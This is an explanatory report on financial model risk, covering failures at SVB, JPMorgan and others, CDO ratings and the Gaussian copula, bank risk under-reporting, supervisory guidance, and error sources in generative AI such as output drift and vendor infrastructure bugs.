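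On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. The failure cost the federal fund that insures deposits an estimated $16.1 billion, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's review, as quoted by beSpacific. The deposit assumption was only one cause. About 94% of the deposits were uninsured, and many belonged to companies that shared the same investors and heard the same news. A bank with the same bonds and steadier customers might have survived. Without the assumption, though, the bank would have had to sell bonds or buy protection against higher rates sooner.

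### The limits of hindsight

People at the time saw these warnings alongside many others that came to nothing, so they were less obvious than they look now that the losses are known. SVB had been breaching its long-term limit for years while it grew and made money, and its managers could have taken that as a sign that the limit was too strict. On 1 March 2023, nine days before the bank failed, 12 of the 24 share analysts who covered it recommended buying and 11 recommended holding, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. However, the analysts could not see everything that the managers saw.

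Studying only failures also makes a warning look more reliable than it is. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 firms breach a risk limit and ignore it, and that 15 of them later suffer a large loss. Of the 700 firms that stay within their limits, five suffer a large loss. An investigator who examines only the 20 losses will find an ignored breach before 15 of them, or 75%. Yet only 5% of the firms that ignored a breach suffered a large loss. That is still seven times the rate among the other firms, so a breach is worth acting on.

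Five cases that ended in large losses can show how an error got past a firm's controls, but not how often controls work or how much a particular control would have reduced the loss. Nobody knows those figures, because firms rarely publish the errors they catch early or the warnings that prove harmless. Errors that nobody has found are also missing from the record.

The people who wrote the accounts had their own interests. JPMorgan and the Federal Reserve investigated themselves, although a Senate subcommittee and an inspector general also examined the same events. Settlement orders contain findings that no court tested and that the firms agreed not to contest in those proceedings.

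### Errors nobody saw and errors somebody ignored

A firm needs a better test to find errors that nobody has seen. Staff found two of the errors by comparing one model with another. An employee at AXA Rosenberg compared a new version of the model with the old one, and Two Sigma's staff compared the forecasts of models that should have differed. JPMorgan's reviewers could have made such a comparison but decided against it.

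If someone has already seen an error and not acted, another test may only produce another warning that is ignored. At AXA Rosenberg, the employee who found the mistake correctly identified its cause and remedy, but had no authority to order the repair and was told to stay silent. Effective challenge requires influence as well as skill, and the firm had given staff no safe way to report a problem without going through the senior official. At SVB, managers subject to a risk limit could change the model used to check whether they had met it. A bank can prevent this by requiring independent approval for such a change and reporting results under both the old and new assumptions for a year.

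The line between hidden and seen errors is not always clear, because an error that one employee knows about can still be hidden from the managers who could stop it. In the table, an error counts as seen once anyone in the firm knew of it. The losses are totals for each case, and the share due to the models at JPMorgan and SVB is unknown.

| Firm | What nobody saw | What somebody saw and did not act on | Loss |
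|---|---|---|---|
| **AXA Rosenberg** | Missing conversion in the code, for 26 months from April 2007 | The same error, for a further three to four months before repair and nearly ten before clients heard | $216.8 million for clients |
| **Zillow** | Price forecasts that were too high, for up to about four months on homes bought in the third quarter of 2021 | No clear evidence | About $304 million in one quarter |
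| **JPMorgan** | Wrong formula in a spreadsheet, for more than three months from January 2012 | Error-prone manual process, noted at approval; more than 330 breaches of limits and advisory thresholds in four months | At least $6.2 billion |
| **Two Sigma** | Alleged changes to at least fourteen models, from November 2021 until staff noticed in 2023 | Unprotected model settings, for more than four years from March 2019 | At least $165 million for clients |
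| **Silicon Valley Bank** | Forecasts of interest income that were too high, until October 2022 | Breaches of long-term risk limits, on and off from 2017; a changed deposit assumption, for eleven months from April 2022 | Failure of the bank; about $16.1 billion for the deposit insurance fund |

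## What happens when many firms share the same model error?

A firm that checks its own model can miss an error that its competitors share, because the check often relies on the same data, assumptions or market prices. Many firms then take losses at once.

Suppose 20 lenders each have a 5% chance of a serious model error in any year, and each error costs $100 million. If the lenders build their own models and the errors are unrelated, one lender a year suffers such a loss on average, and the chance that ten or more do so in the same year is about one in 90 million. If all 20 use the same model, they lose nothing in most years, but about once in 20 years they lose $2 billion together. The average combined loss is $100 million a year in both cases, and each lender's own risk is 5%, so a lender can't tell from its own records which situation it is in. The Federal Reserve and OCC want a bank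 to look for assumptions that its own models have in common, but the bank can't inspect its competitors' models.

Firms can also lose money together because they react to a loss in the same way, even if their models differ. This probably caused a sudden run of losses in share trading in August 2007, whereas the mortgage losses of 2007 and 2008 came largely from an assumption that firms shared.

### How pooling and tranching work

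Before the 2008 crisis, banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold investors rights to the repayments. A pool is no safer than its average loan, so banks divided the rights into tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the method with two bonds. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. The junior tranche pays $1 only if both bonds pay. The senior tranche pays $1 unless both default.

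If the two bonds default independently, the senior tranche fails 1% of the time (10% × 10%), and the junior tranche fails 19% of the time. The bank has made a fairly safe security out of two risky ones. But if the bonds always default together, the senior tranche fails 10% of the time and is no safer than either bond.

The junior tranche is hard to sell to cautious investors, so the bank can repeat the process. It combines junior tranches from two separate pools and divides the result into a new junior and a new senior tranche. The new senior tranche fails only if both old junior tranches fail, which happens 3.6% of the time (19% × 19%) if all the defaults are unrelated. Under that assumption, this tranche is safer than the original bonds, although the bank made it from the riskiest parts of the two pools.

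Securities of this general kind are called collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. Many CDOs contained tranches of mortgage pools, so they divided risk that banks had already divided once. Rating agencies graded the tranches, with AAA as the top grade. About 60% of such products worldwide had an AAA rating, compared with less than 1% of company bonds.

### What the Gaussian copula assumed

To grade a tranche, an agency had to estimate how likely it was that many loans would default together. The usual tool was the Gaussian copula, a family of formulas that combine each borrower's chance of default with an assumption about how the defaults are related. *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces the first version used in finance to Oldrich Vasicek, who developed it for bank loans between 1987 and 1991. David Li later extended the approach by borrowing from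 actuaries, who used copulas to model how one spouse's death raises the other's risk of dying.

A common version gives every borrower a score:

score = √ρ × state of the economy + √(1 − ρ) × the borrower's own luck

The economy and the borrower's luck are separate random numbers from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The borrower defaults if the score falls below a cut-off, which is about −2.05 for a 2% chance of default. The correlation, ρ, ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how much the borrowers' scores depend on the economy. At 0 the economy has no effect on anyone, and at 1 all the borrowers have the same score and default together.

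Vasicek found an exact formula for the chance of any given level of defaults in a very large pool of similar loans. If each borrower has a 2% chance of default, the average share of defaults is 2% whatever the correlation. But the chance that more than 20% of borrowers default is about one in 28,000 if the correlation is 0.1, one in 150 if it is 0.3, and one in 40 if it is 0.6. An analyst who assumes a correlation of 0.1 when it is actually 0.3 therefore underestimates that chance by a factor of almost 200.

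Past defaults may not reveal the mistake. In half of all periods, fewer than 1.5% of the borrowers default if the correlation is 0.1, and fewer than 0.7% if it is 0.3. The pool with the higher correlation is more dangerous, but it usually looks safer until there is a bad year.

The rating agencies had little evidence on how defaults in different mortgage securities were related, and relied largely on judgement. In 2001 Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by the same type of mortgage, the figure it also used for companies in one industry. Default records for subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with weak credit, began only in the 1990s and covered a period when house prices rose almost constantly.

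### How repackaging magnified small errors

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each to test how much a wrong estimate matters. Every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, in which case it lost half its value. The correlation was 0.20 between bonds in the same pool and zero between bonds in different pools. In each pool, a junior tranche absorbed the first 6% of losses, a middle tranche the next 6%, and a senior tranche the rest. The researchers then combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided it into tranches in the same way.

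They rated each tranche by how often it suffered a loss, then changed one assumption at a time. The table leaves out the plus and minus signs in the ratings.

| | Original assumptions | Default probability of 7.5% | Default probability of 10% | Correlation of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Senior tranche of one pool** | AAA | AAA | A | A |
| **Middle tranche of one pool** | BBB | B | CCC | BB |
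| **Middle tranche after repackaging** | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | B |

If the true default probability were 7.5%, the bonds would still be rated BB, but the repackaged middle tranche would fall from AAA to BBB. At 10%, the expected payment would fall by about 2.6% for the bonds, 8% for a middle tranche of one pool, and 50% for the repackaged tranche.

The repackaged tranche got its AAA rating because few of the 40 middle tranches were likely to fail at the same time. If one pool happens to have more defaults than expected, the other 39 can make up for it. But if the analyst has underestimated the default probability, the estimate is wrong for all 40 pools, and combining them does not average out the error.

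The simulation did not represent any particular market, and it assumed that defaults in different pools were unrelated. Real mortgage pools often contained loans from the same regions and years, so a fall in house prices could damage many of them at once. In March 2007, an investment firm asked the rating agency Fitch what would happen to its model if house prices fell by 1% to 2% for an extended period. According to the firm's chief executive, whom Coval and colleagues quote, Fitch replied that the model would break down completely, and that with a 2% fall the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

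House prices did fall, and 27 of 30 AAA-rated tranches in mortgage-related and similar CDOs that the bank Merrill Lynch had arranged in 2007 were downgraded to junk, meaning below investment grade. Citigroup lost $34 billion on such CDOs, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

A second rating gave investors less protection than they might have expected. More than 80% of the tranches studied in *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) had ratings from two or three agencies, but the three main agencies all offered rating tools based on the Gaussian copula. Tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, perhaps because issuers had shopped around for the best grade. A second agency could also catch a mistake that only the first had made. Moody's admitted in 2008 that a bug in one of its models had led it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of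 securities. Another agency with different code could have found that bug, but it would have missed an error in any assumption about house prices that the two agencies shared.

### Why people used a formula they distrusted

In *Recipe for Disaster* (2009), a widely read magazine article, the journalist Felix Salmon wrote that users had largely ignored warnings about the Gaussian copula formula because it made them so much money. *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) examined what users thought of the formula, drawing on interviews with 29 specialists in financial modelling, eight of whom were interviewed before the crisis began in mid-2007. Five of those eight gave an opinion of the formula, and four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth came closest to defending it but said that it tended to underestimate extreme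 events.

One flaw was easy to see. The correlation describes the loans in a pool, so it should be the same for every tranche, but modellers had to use a different correlation for each tranche to match market prices.

They kept using the formula partly because of how banks paid traders. A CDO deal might last ten years, but traders wanted the bank to count all the expected profit in the first year, when it would raise their bonuses. Auditors were more likely to allow this if the bank valued the deal with the model everyone else used. Risk controllers usually used the same model to check whether traders had protected a deal against price changes.

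Every month, banks also sent their prices for a set of hypothetical CDOs to a service called Totem, and learned how close those prices were to the average. This kind of benchmarking makes a bank look wrong if it has corrected a mistake that the others still make. One modeller told MacKenzie and Spears that a trader with a better model might lose money for years while everyone else set prices with the old one. Modellers at JPMorgan had developed the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it only a year later, because everyone else had.

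These specialists mostly worked on CDOs made from company debt, which caused large but survivable losses. The losses that crippled banks came from mortgage CDOs. At the rating agencies, one group graded the mortgage securities, and another used those grades to assess the CDOs. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) describes how the two groups had developed quite different methods. A mistake in the first group's grade became an input to the second group's model, as in any decision chain.

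Some firms deliberately took advantage of the agencies' models. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used software to find the highest-yielding securities that would still produce large AAA tranches. Investors usually demand higher yields for securities they consider riskier, so the software tended to select those whose risk the agencies had underestimated most. Other firms did no analysis of their own. A senior figure at a company that managed mortgage CDOs gave MacKenzie a blank stare when asked which correlation model the company had used.

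Many users of the formula knew its faults but had reasons to keep using it, and many buyers relied on ratings without examining the model behind them. It is therefore too simple to say that the formula fooled the market. This account depends partly on interviews, and people who spoke after the crisis may have wanted to avoid blame, so the criticisms that MacKenzie and Spears heard before the crisis are stronger evidence.

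### When firms sell at the same time

CDO specialists had already experienced a common reaction in May 2005. Several hedge funds, private investment funds that often trade with borrowed money, had all sold insurance against losses on the riskiest tranches and bought it on the middle ones. On 5 May, Standard & Poor's downgraded General Motors and Ford to junk. People told MacKenzie and Spears that one large fund then closed its position by buying back insurance on the riskiest tranches. This raised the price, so the other funds lost money and rushed to buy as well, which raised it further.

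A bigger episode followed in August 2007, when funds that used computer models to trade shares suddenly lost money. The press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month up to the middle of August. The funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy with real share prices. Each day the strategy bought American shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The two sides were equal in value, so a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect.

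| August 2007 | Return with positions of twice the fund's capital | Return with positions of eight times its capital |
|---|---|---|
| **Tuesday 7** | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| **Wednesday 8** | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| **Thursday 9** | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| **Friday 10** | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Khandani and Lo chose the larger positions because the strategy had become less profitable. Its average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, as more money went into this kind of trading. A fund needed positions about four times as large to earn as much as it had in 1998.

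They think at least one large fund or bank had to sell its shares quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. Other funds held many of the same shares because they used similar methods, the same historical data and often the same commercial risk models. The forced sales pushed down the prices of shares these funds owned, while purchases to close short positions pushed up the prices of shares they had bet against. The funds cut their positions to limit losses, which moved prices further in the same directions.

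Suppose a fund has $100 million in capital and positions worth eight times that. If it holds its positions from Tuesday to Friday, it loses $27.4 million in the first three days, regains $23.7 million on Friday, and ends up $3.7 million down. If it halves its positions on Wednesday evening, it saves $5.7 million on Thursday but misses $11.8 million on Friday, so it loses $9.9 million in total. Selling on Wednesday is still reasonable, because the fund can't know that prices will recover, and its lenders might force it to sell anyway.

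The returns in the table are calculated from observed share prices and the rules of the strategy. Khandani and Lo had no records of the funds' trades, so they inferred the forced sale, the seller's identity and motive, and the size of the other funds' positions. They called their explanation tentative, but two facts support it. The American market as a whole rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general fall could not explain the first losses. The rebound on Friday also suggests that prices had moved because firms needed to trade quickly, rather than because of lasting bad news about the companies.

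In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used more detailed trading data and placed the main wave of selling on the morning of Monday 6 August, with a smaller one on 1 August. They also found signs that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares began withdrawing money on Wednesday 8 August. They concluded that the whole disruption began in July and continued until the end of the year.

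The funds' methods for choosing shares may have been sound even if their risk models were not. Khandani and Lo imagined many funds that buy shares with odd identification numbers and sell short those with even ones. If one fund has to close its positions quickly, all the others lose money, regardless of how good the method is. The finance chief of the bank Goldman Sachs described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which would be practically impossible if returns followed a bell curve. Khandani and Lo argued that risk models based on past prices may have failed to allow for what happens when many funds try to leave the same trade.

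### What one firm can see

A firm can find a common assumption by examining its own model, without knowing anything about its competitors. For example, it can ask what happens if house prices fall, as the investment firm asked Fitch. Comparing results with other firms is unlikely to reveal an assumption they all share, and the same may be true for companies that use the same language model. The firm also can't easily find out how many others depend on the assumption, so even if it discovers the error, it may underestimate how far prices will fall when the others discover it too.

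A common reaction is harder to find because it depends on what other firms own, how much they have borrowed and when they will sell. A validator could test a fund's rule to "halve all positions after a 15% loss" on past data and find that it reduces losses. But the test would probably assume that the fund can sell without moving prices much, which is untrue if 50 other funds have similar rules.

There were signs of crowding before August 2007. The simulated strategy's profits had fallen, and returns on different types of hedge fund had become more closely correlated. A fund that noticed could have borrowed less, or tested what it would lose if all its competitors sold on the same day. But the test would have required guessing how much competitors owned, and borrowing less would have meant smaller positions and lower profits in the years when nothing went wrong. Khandani and Lo thought it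 might be impossible to map the links between funds, banks and lenders without more regulatory oversight, because firms keep their strategies secret to protect them.

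## Has model risk management worked in banks?

Nobody knows whether model risk management has reduced banks' losses overall. But researchers have good evidence that banks' models tend to understate risk when a low estimate saves the bank money, even if supervisors have approved them.

### Why success is hard to measure

The controls succeed if they save a bank more than they cost, by helping it find errors sooner or avoid them altogether. A bank can add up the cost from salaries and consultants' fees, but it can't easily estimate the savings. If a reviewer had found AXA Rosenberg's missing conversion before the launch, the reviewer would have recorded it in one line of a report, and nobody would have known how much it could have cost clients.

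Counting failures is not enough to tell whether model risk management has worked. JPMorgan's losses and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank both came after the 2011 guidance, so the guidance did not prevent them, but it may have prevented others. Suppose that, without the controls, each of 30 large banks would have a 2% chance a year of a large model loss. Together they would have nine such losses on average over 15 years. If the controls halved the risk, the average would be four or five, but chance alone typically moves a count of nine by about three, so the difference could easily be luck. Nobody knows how many losses there would actually have been without the controls.

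The Federal Reserve and OCC issued the guidance to all their banks at the same time, which left no comparison group among those banks. The guidance reached FDIC-supervised banks only in 2017, but they are an imperfect comparison because they were generally smaller and some may have followed it already. Bisetti (2023) used a comparison group to study a broader question, the effect of lighter supervision by the Federal Reserve. At banks that received less supervision, the ratio of the market value of equity to its book value fell by about 7% compared with similar banks. This suggests that supervision can be worth more to shareholders than it costs them, but model risk management is only one part of supervision.

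### When a low estimate saves money

Regulators require banks to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors are affected. Riskier assets require more capital. Large banks can use their own models to measure the risk if supervisors approve. Banks with little capital find it especially expensive to raise more, so they have the most to gain from a low estimate of risk.

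*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) looked for this effect in the trading businesses of 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. It counted exceptions, the days when losses exceeded value at risk (VaR). A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, so exceptions should still occur on 1% of days, or about 0.63 times a quarter. The average over the whole period was close to that, at 0.54, but banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter in 2002–2006 and 1.52 in 2007–2009.

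The researchers compared each bank with itself at other times and adjusted for anything that affected all the banks in a given quarter. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the sample, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. That increase is more than twice the average.

Begley and colleagues used the Basel Committee's zones to test whether the banks that lost capital in the crisis just had worse models. A bank with four exceptions in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would put it in the amber zone. A bank with five has already incurred much of the penalty for that move, so it risks less by understating its VaR. Banks just above the boundary had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. This supports the incentive explanation but doesn't prove it, because a bank with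 five exceptions may also have a slightly worse model than a bank with four.

Banks can lower their value-at-risk (VaR) estimates without falsifying anything, because they have to choose a method and a period of past data. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods.

Lending offers a more direct comparison, because several banks often share one large loan and each estimates the same borrower's probability of default. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital gave lower estimates. An earlier version, *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), covers 15 banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loans, and another's were 69% above it. A bank whose main capital ratio was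 one percentage point lower gave estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital reached about one percentage point.

Such gaps can save a bank a lot of capital. For a typical corporate loan, lowering the estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the share of the loan that counts towards the capital requirement from 90% to 75%, so the bank needs a sixth less capital for it.

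The link between less capital and lower risk estimates also appeared within individual banks as their capital changed, which suggests that it isn't only because some banks are more optimistic than others. It was stronger for private companies, where there is less public information that could contradict a low estimate. Plosser and Santos compared the banks' estimates with each other, not with later defaults, so they couldn't tell whether the low estimates were wrong or the high ones too cautious.

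*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used data on defaults. Germany let banks base capital on their own models from 2007, but the banks had to move their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. A company could therefore have loans from two banks, only one of whose capital requirements depended on its estimate of the company's probability of default. In the 2021 working-paper version, estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital. If the estimate that didn't affect capital was 1%, the one that did would typically be between 0.71% and 0.78%.

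The low estimates were also wrong. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. Yet they charged the same companies similar or higher interest rates on these loans, which suggests they knew about risk that their reported estimates left out.

The estimate for an existing customer did not change significantly when the loan moved to the new system, so the banks do not seem to have simply edited the numbers. The estimates understated actual default rates more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and one point in 2010. Behn and colleagues likened this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For example, if loan officers learn which weak borrowers the model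 rates too favourably, they can lend more to them, and its estimates will become less accurate even though no one has changed the model.

### What the studies mean for bank controls

All three studies tested only the models that banks use to calculate capital. In a model that sets interest rates, by contrast, a low estimate of risk makes the bank charge too little and lose money. That may be why the German banks' interest rates reflected risk better than the estimates they reported. Individual employees can still gain from such an error.

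The studies did not measure the effect of the 2011 guidance. It did not apply to the German banks, and most of Begley and colleagues' data predated it. Most of Plosser and Santos's data came from after April 2011, so differences linked to capital persisted under the guidance, at least in its first years, but they might have been larger without it.

Still, these models had already been through some of the controls, which did not remove the bias. German banks had to validate and recalibrate them regularly, and supervisors delayed approval until they felt comfortable with each one. The researchers found the bias by comparing estimates with outcomes and with other banks' estimates, two tests that banks are also supposed to use. A bank can compare its own estimates with defaults, but it normally can't see other lenders' estimates for the same borrower. Supervisors can see those estimates and could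 compare them every quarter.

### The dispute over the 2011 guidance

Many of the banks' complaints were about how strictly examiners applied the guidance. The law firm Davis Polk wrote in *Key changes under the federal banking agencies’ revised model risk management guidance* (2026) that examiners had long treated it as if it were law. Many people also found it too prescriptive and unclear in important places. Another law firm, Orrick, wrote in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that banks had invested heavily in regular validations, documentation and dedicated teams. Small community banks in particular faced a stricter reading than the agencies had intended.

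The guidance's legal status added to the confusion. In 2019 Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7* that the guidance was a "rule" under a law that lets Congress overturn agencies' decisions. That law also covers some non-binding guidance, so the GAO's conclusion left unclear how far a bank could depart from the text. The OCC later had to clarify that community banks did not need to validate their models every year, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. The 2011 text calls for a yearly review, which can be much shorter than a full validation.

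Banks also complained about delays. In October 2025 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, warned that outdated supervision was slowing the introduction of tools against fraud and other risks (PYMNTS, *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation*, 2025). Delay can itself be a form of model risk. If a new fraud model would save a bank $200,000 a month, a six-month delay would cost it $1.2 million. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) asked for controls in proportion to risk, and the agencies largely agreed. The OCC announced the new guidance as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden" and fit supervision to each bank's size and use of models.

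The people who ran the controls mostly wanted to keep them. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* that senior model risk managers disagreed with the Bank Policy Institute's call for repeal and wanted more consistent supervision instead. After the change, Risk.net's *Hopes, fears and ‘mass confusion’* quoted one executive as saying "nobody knows what to do", although banks also welcomed the freedom to decide which reviews mattered most. A validator who wants a profitable department to stop using a model probably has more influence if an examiner may ask about it later. Neither side is neutral, since validators' jobs depend on the controls and the banks' lobbyists represent companies that save money without them.

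An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), defended the 2011 guidance as a response to the 2008 crisis, saying that too few independent people had challenged the models behind it. This is a good argument for having critics inside a bank. But many users of the Gaussian copula, one of those models, already knew its faults, so more reviews would have helped only if the reviewers could also have stopped its use.

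### Staffing, backlogs and findings

Both sides of the dispute could be right if banks spend too much time on harmless models and too little on dangerous ones, and surveys provide some evidence that they do. Banks told Risk.net that they were using scarce staff to validate models of limited importance (*Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*). The industry association ProSight (2026) surveyed institutions just before the American rules changed. More than half reviewed even their lower-tier models every year, but about a quarter did not report a full independent validation of their riskiest models at least every two years.

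Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey* (2025) covered 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa. The banks validated 39% of their models every year, but validated just over a quarter only once every five years, once ever or never. Medium-sized banks had an average of 132 models, excluding the largest outliers, and two thirds of these banks had ten or fewer validators. If a bank with 132 models and eight validators checked every model each year, each validator would have less than three weeks per model.

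Banks' validation workload is growing. In a survey reported in McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*, the number of validations rose by more than 10% in a year, and about 80% of banks expected more models to need validation in the next. McKinsey estimated that automation can cut validation time by 30% to 50%. Banks in Deloitte's survey had seen less benefit so far, with 26% saying that automation had made validation significantly more efficient and 36% noticing no effect. More staff would help, but 69% of ProSight's respondents named cost as a barrier to expanding validation, the same share as in a 2024 survey by RMA, the bank risk managers' association.

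Validators have become more independent, at least formally. In the RMA survey, 85% of institutions kept validation within an independent control group, up from 64% in 2022. But at 30% of the banks in Deloitte's survey, developers did at least some of the monitoring of their own models in use, and at about half the banks the model's owner usually came from the development team. This weakness is worth correcting, given how incentives affected estimates in the three studies.

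It is less clear that validators can get a model changed or stopped. In ProSight's survey, 82% said a review could lead to a new finding, but only 40% said their institution would pause a model because of a sufficiently serious one. Banks have even less influence over suppliers. Only 2% said vendors explained the hidden parts of their models very or extremely well, yet 96% had not ended any vendor contracts over poor model controls in three years. Many banks also lack written plans for the failure of a top-tier model, according to *Model Risk*, Risk.net's study of 44 banks.

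In these surveys, bank staff describe their own work, and more of that work does not necessarily mean fewer errors. Even a count of findings would be ambiguous, because a bank with 200 findings may have bad models or careful validators. To judge its validators, a bank could record how long each error they found had affected decisions, and estimate what the error would have cost over another year.

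### Which controls have evidence behind them

The strongest evidence is for testing a model's predictions against outcomes and against other estimates of the same quantity. These tests revealed biased estimates at banks, and researchers can sometimes calculate how often a test will miss a bad model.

There is also good evidence that banks produced lower estimates when they gained from low ones, which is the problem that independent validation is meant to solve. There is much less evidence that independence solves it. The German models had passed validation and official approval, and JPMorgan's reviewers were independent of the office whose model they approved. The argument for giving validators more authority rests mainly on individual cases, such as AXA Rosenberg, where a senior official blocked the repair of a known error.

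A bank hardly needs a study to justify keeping a model inventory, since it can't check a model it doesn't know it has. But the amount of detail in the inventory, the number of risk tiers, the length of the documents and the choice to review models yearly are matters of judgement. Reviewing a model twice as often halves the average time to detect errors that a review can find, but nobody knows what share of all errors those are, or therefore whether the extra reviews are worth doing.

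The 2026 change may provide better evidence. Researchers could compare banks just above and below the new guidance's $30 billion threshold, although large losses may be too rare to show a difference. They could also repeat Plosser and Santos's comparison of how different banks rate the same borrowers. If the ratings from banks with little capital became even more favourable relative to other lenders' ratings, that would be an early sign that the old guidance had been limiting the bias.

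## How do errors arise and spread when companies use generative AI?

Generative AI produces text, code or other content, mostly with large language models. Its mistakes can appear anywhere in a document and often read as smoothly as the correct parts. When a company uses the document in later work, any mistakes in it carry over, and a second AI model that checks the result may make the same mistakes.

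### What differs from a credit score

The example bank's credit model gives one number per applicant, and the bank eventually learns whether each borrower repaid. Suppose the bank also uses a language model to summarise applicants' bank statements. A summary might misstate a figure, leave out a missed rent payment or describe a one-off bonus as regular income. Somebody has to read the statements to check it, because there is no single correct summary to compare it with and repayment a year later is little evidence of its accuracy. A language model's bad summary also usually lacks the typing errors and visible gaps that often put a reader on guard when a tired employee writes one.

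The bank approved its credit model for one purpose, but its employees can use one language model for hundreds. A model's success at one task is weak evidence that it will succeed at another. In September 2026, the analysis firm Signal65 tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and the model completed 276 of 280 tasks that involved acting through software. The same model scored 23.1% on a set of professional spreadsheet questions listed in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best score, 38.3%.

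Error rates are falling. On Signal65's weighted count, Fable 5.1 made 42% fewer errors than the earlier Claude Opus 5. But companies are also giving AI more work and supervising less of it. If the error rate halves while a bank gives AI four times as many tasks, the number of errors doubles.

A language model may also give different answers to the same question. It writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, based on probabilities, and companies usually allow some randomness in the choice. Switching the randomness off doesn't always help, because the number of requests the server handles together can slightly change the calculated probabilities, and so change which token is the most likely. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test in which a large model with the randomness off gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests.

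Khatchadourian and Franco, who work at IBM, gave five models three kinds of financial task and repeated each task 16 times per setting. With randomness turned off, two small models produced identical output every time, but a larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in 12.5% of runs. Database queries stayed the same even with a little randomness, while answers to questions about banks' annual reports matched in 25% to 75% of runs. The researchers counted any change of wording as a difference, so many of the varying answers may have been correct, and a model that repeated the same mistake every time would pass their test. Newer models also gave varying answers in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), with Claude and Gemini the most consistent and Mistral the least.

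This variation makes some of the bank's usual tests harder to interpret. If a validator changes an applicant's income slightly and gets a different summary, they can't tell from one comparison whether the new income or random variation caused the difference.

### When the vendor changes the system

Most companies use language models that run on a vendor's computers, so the answers can get worse even when the company changes nothing. This happened to users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in August and September 2025. Anthropic explained the three causes in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

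On 5 August, a routing bug began sending about 0.8% of ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a version of the model that could take in much longer documents. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers increased the misrouting, which peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

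From 25 August, a wrong setting on another group of servers occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been rare. English answers sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The hardest bug to find was in new code for choosing the next token, which Anthropic also released in late August. To save time, the code made only an approximate list of the most likely tokens, and sometimes the list left out the most likely one. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this fault. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Afterwards, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on factors such as which operations the computer had just run.

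Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the three bugs also caused different symptoms on different machines, which at first looked like normal variation. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic dated the routing bug from 5 August to 4 September and thanked users for the detailed reports that helped it find the faults.

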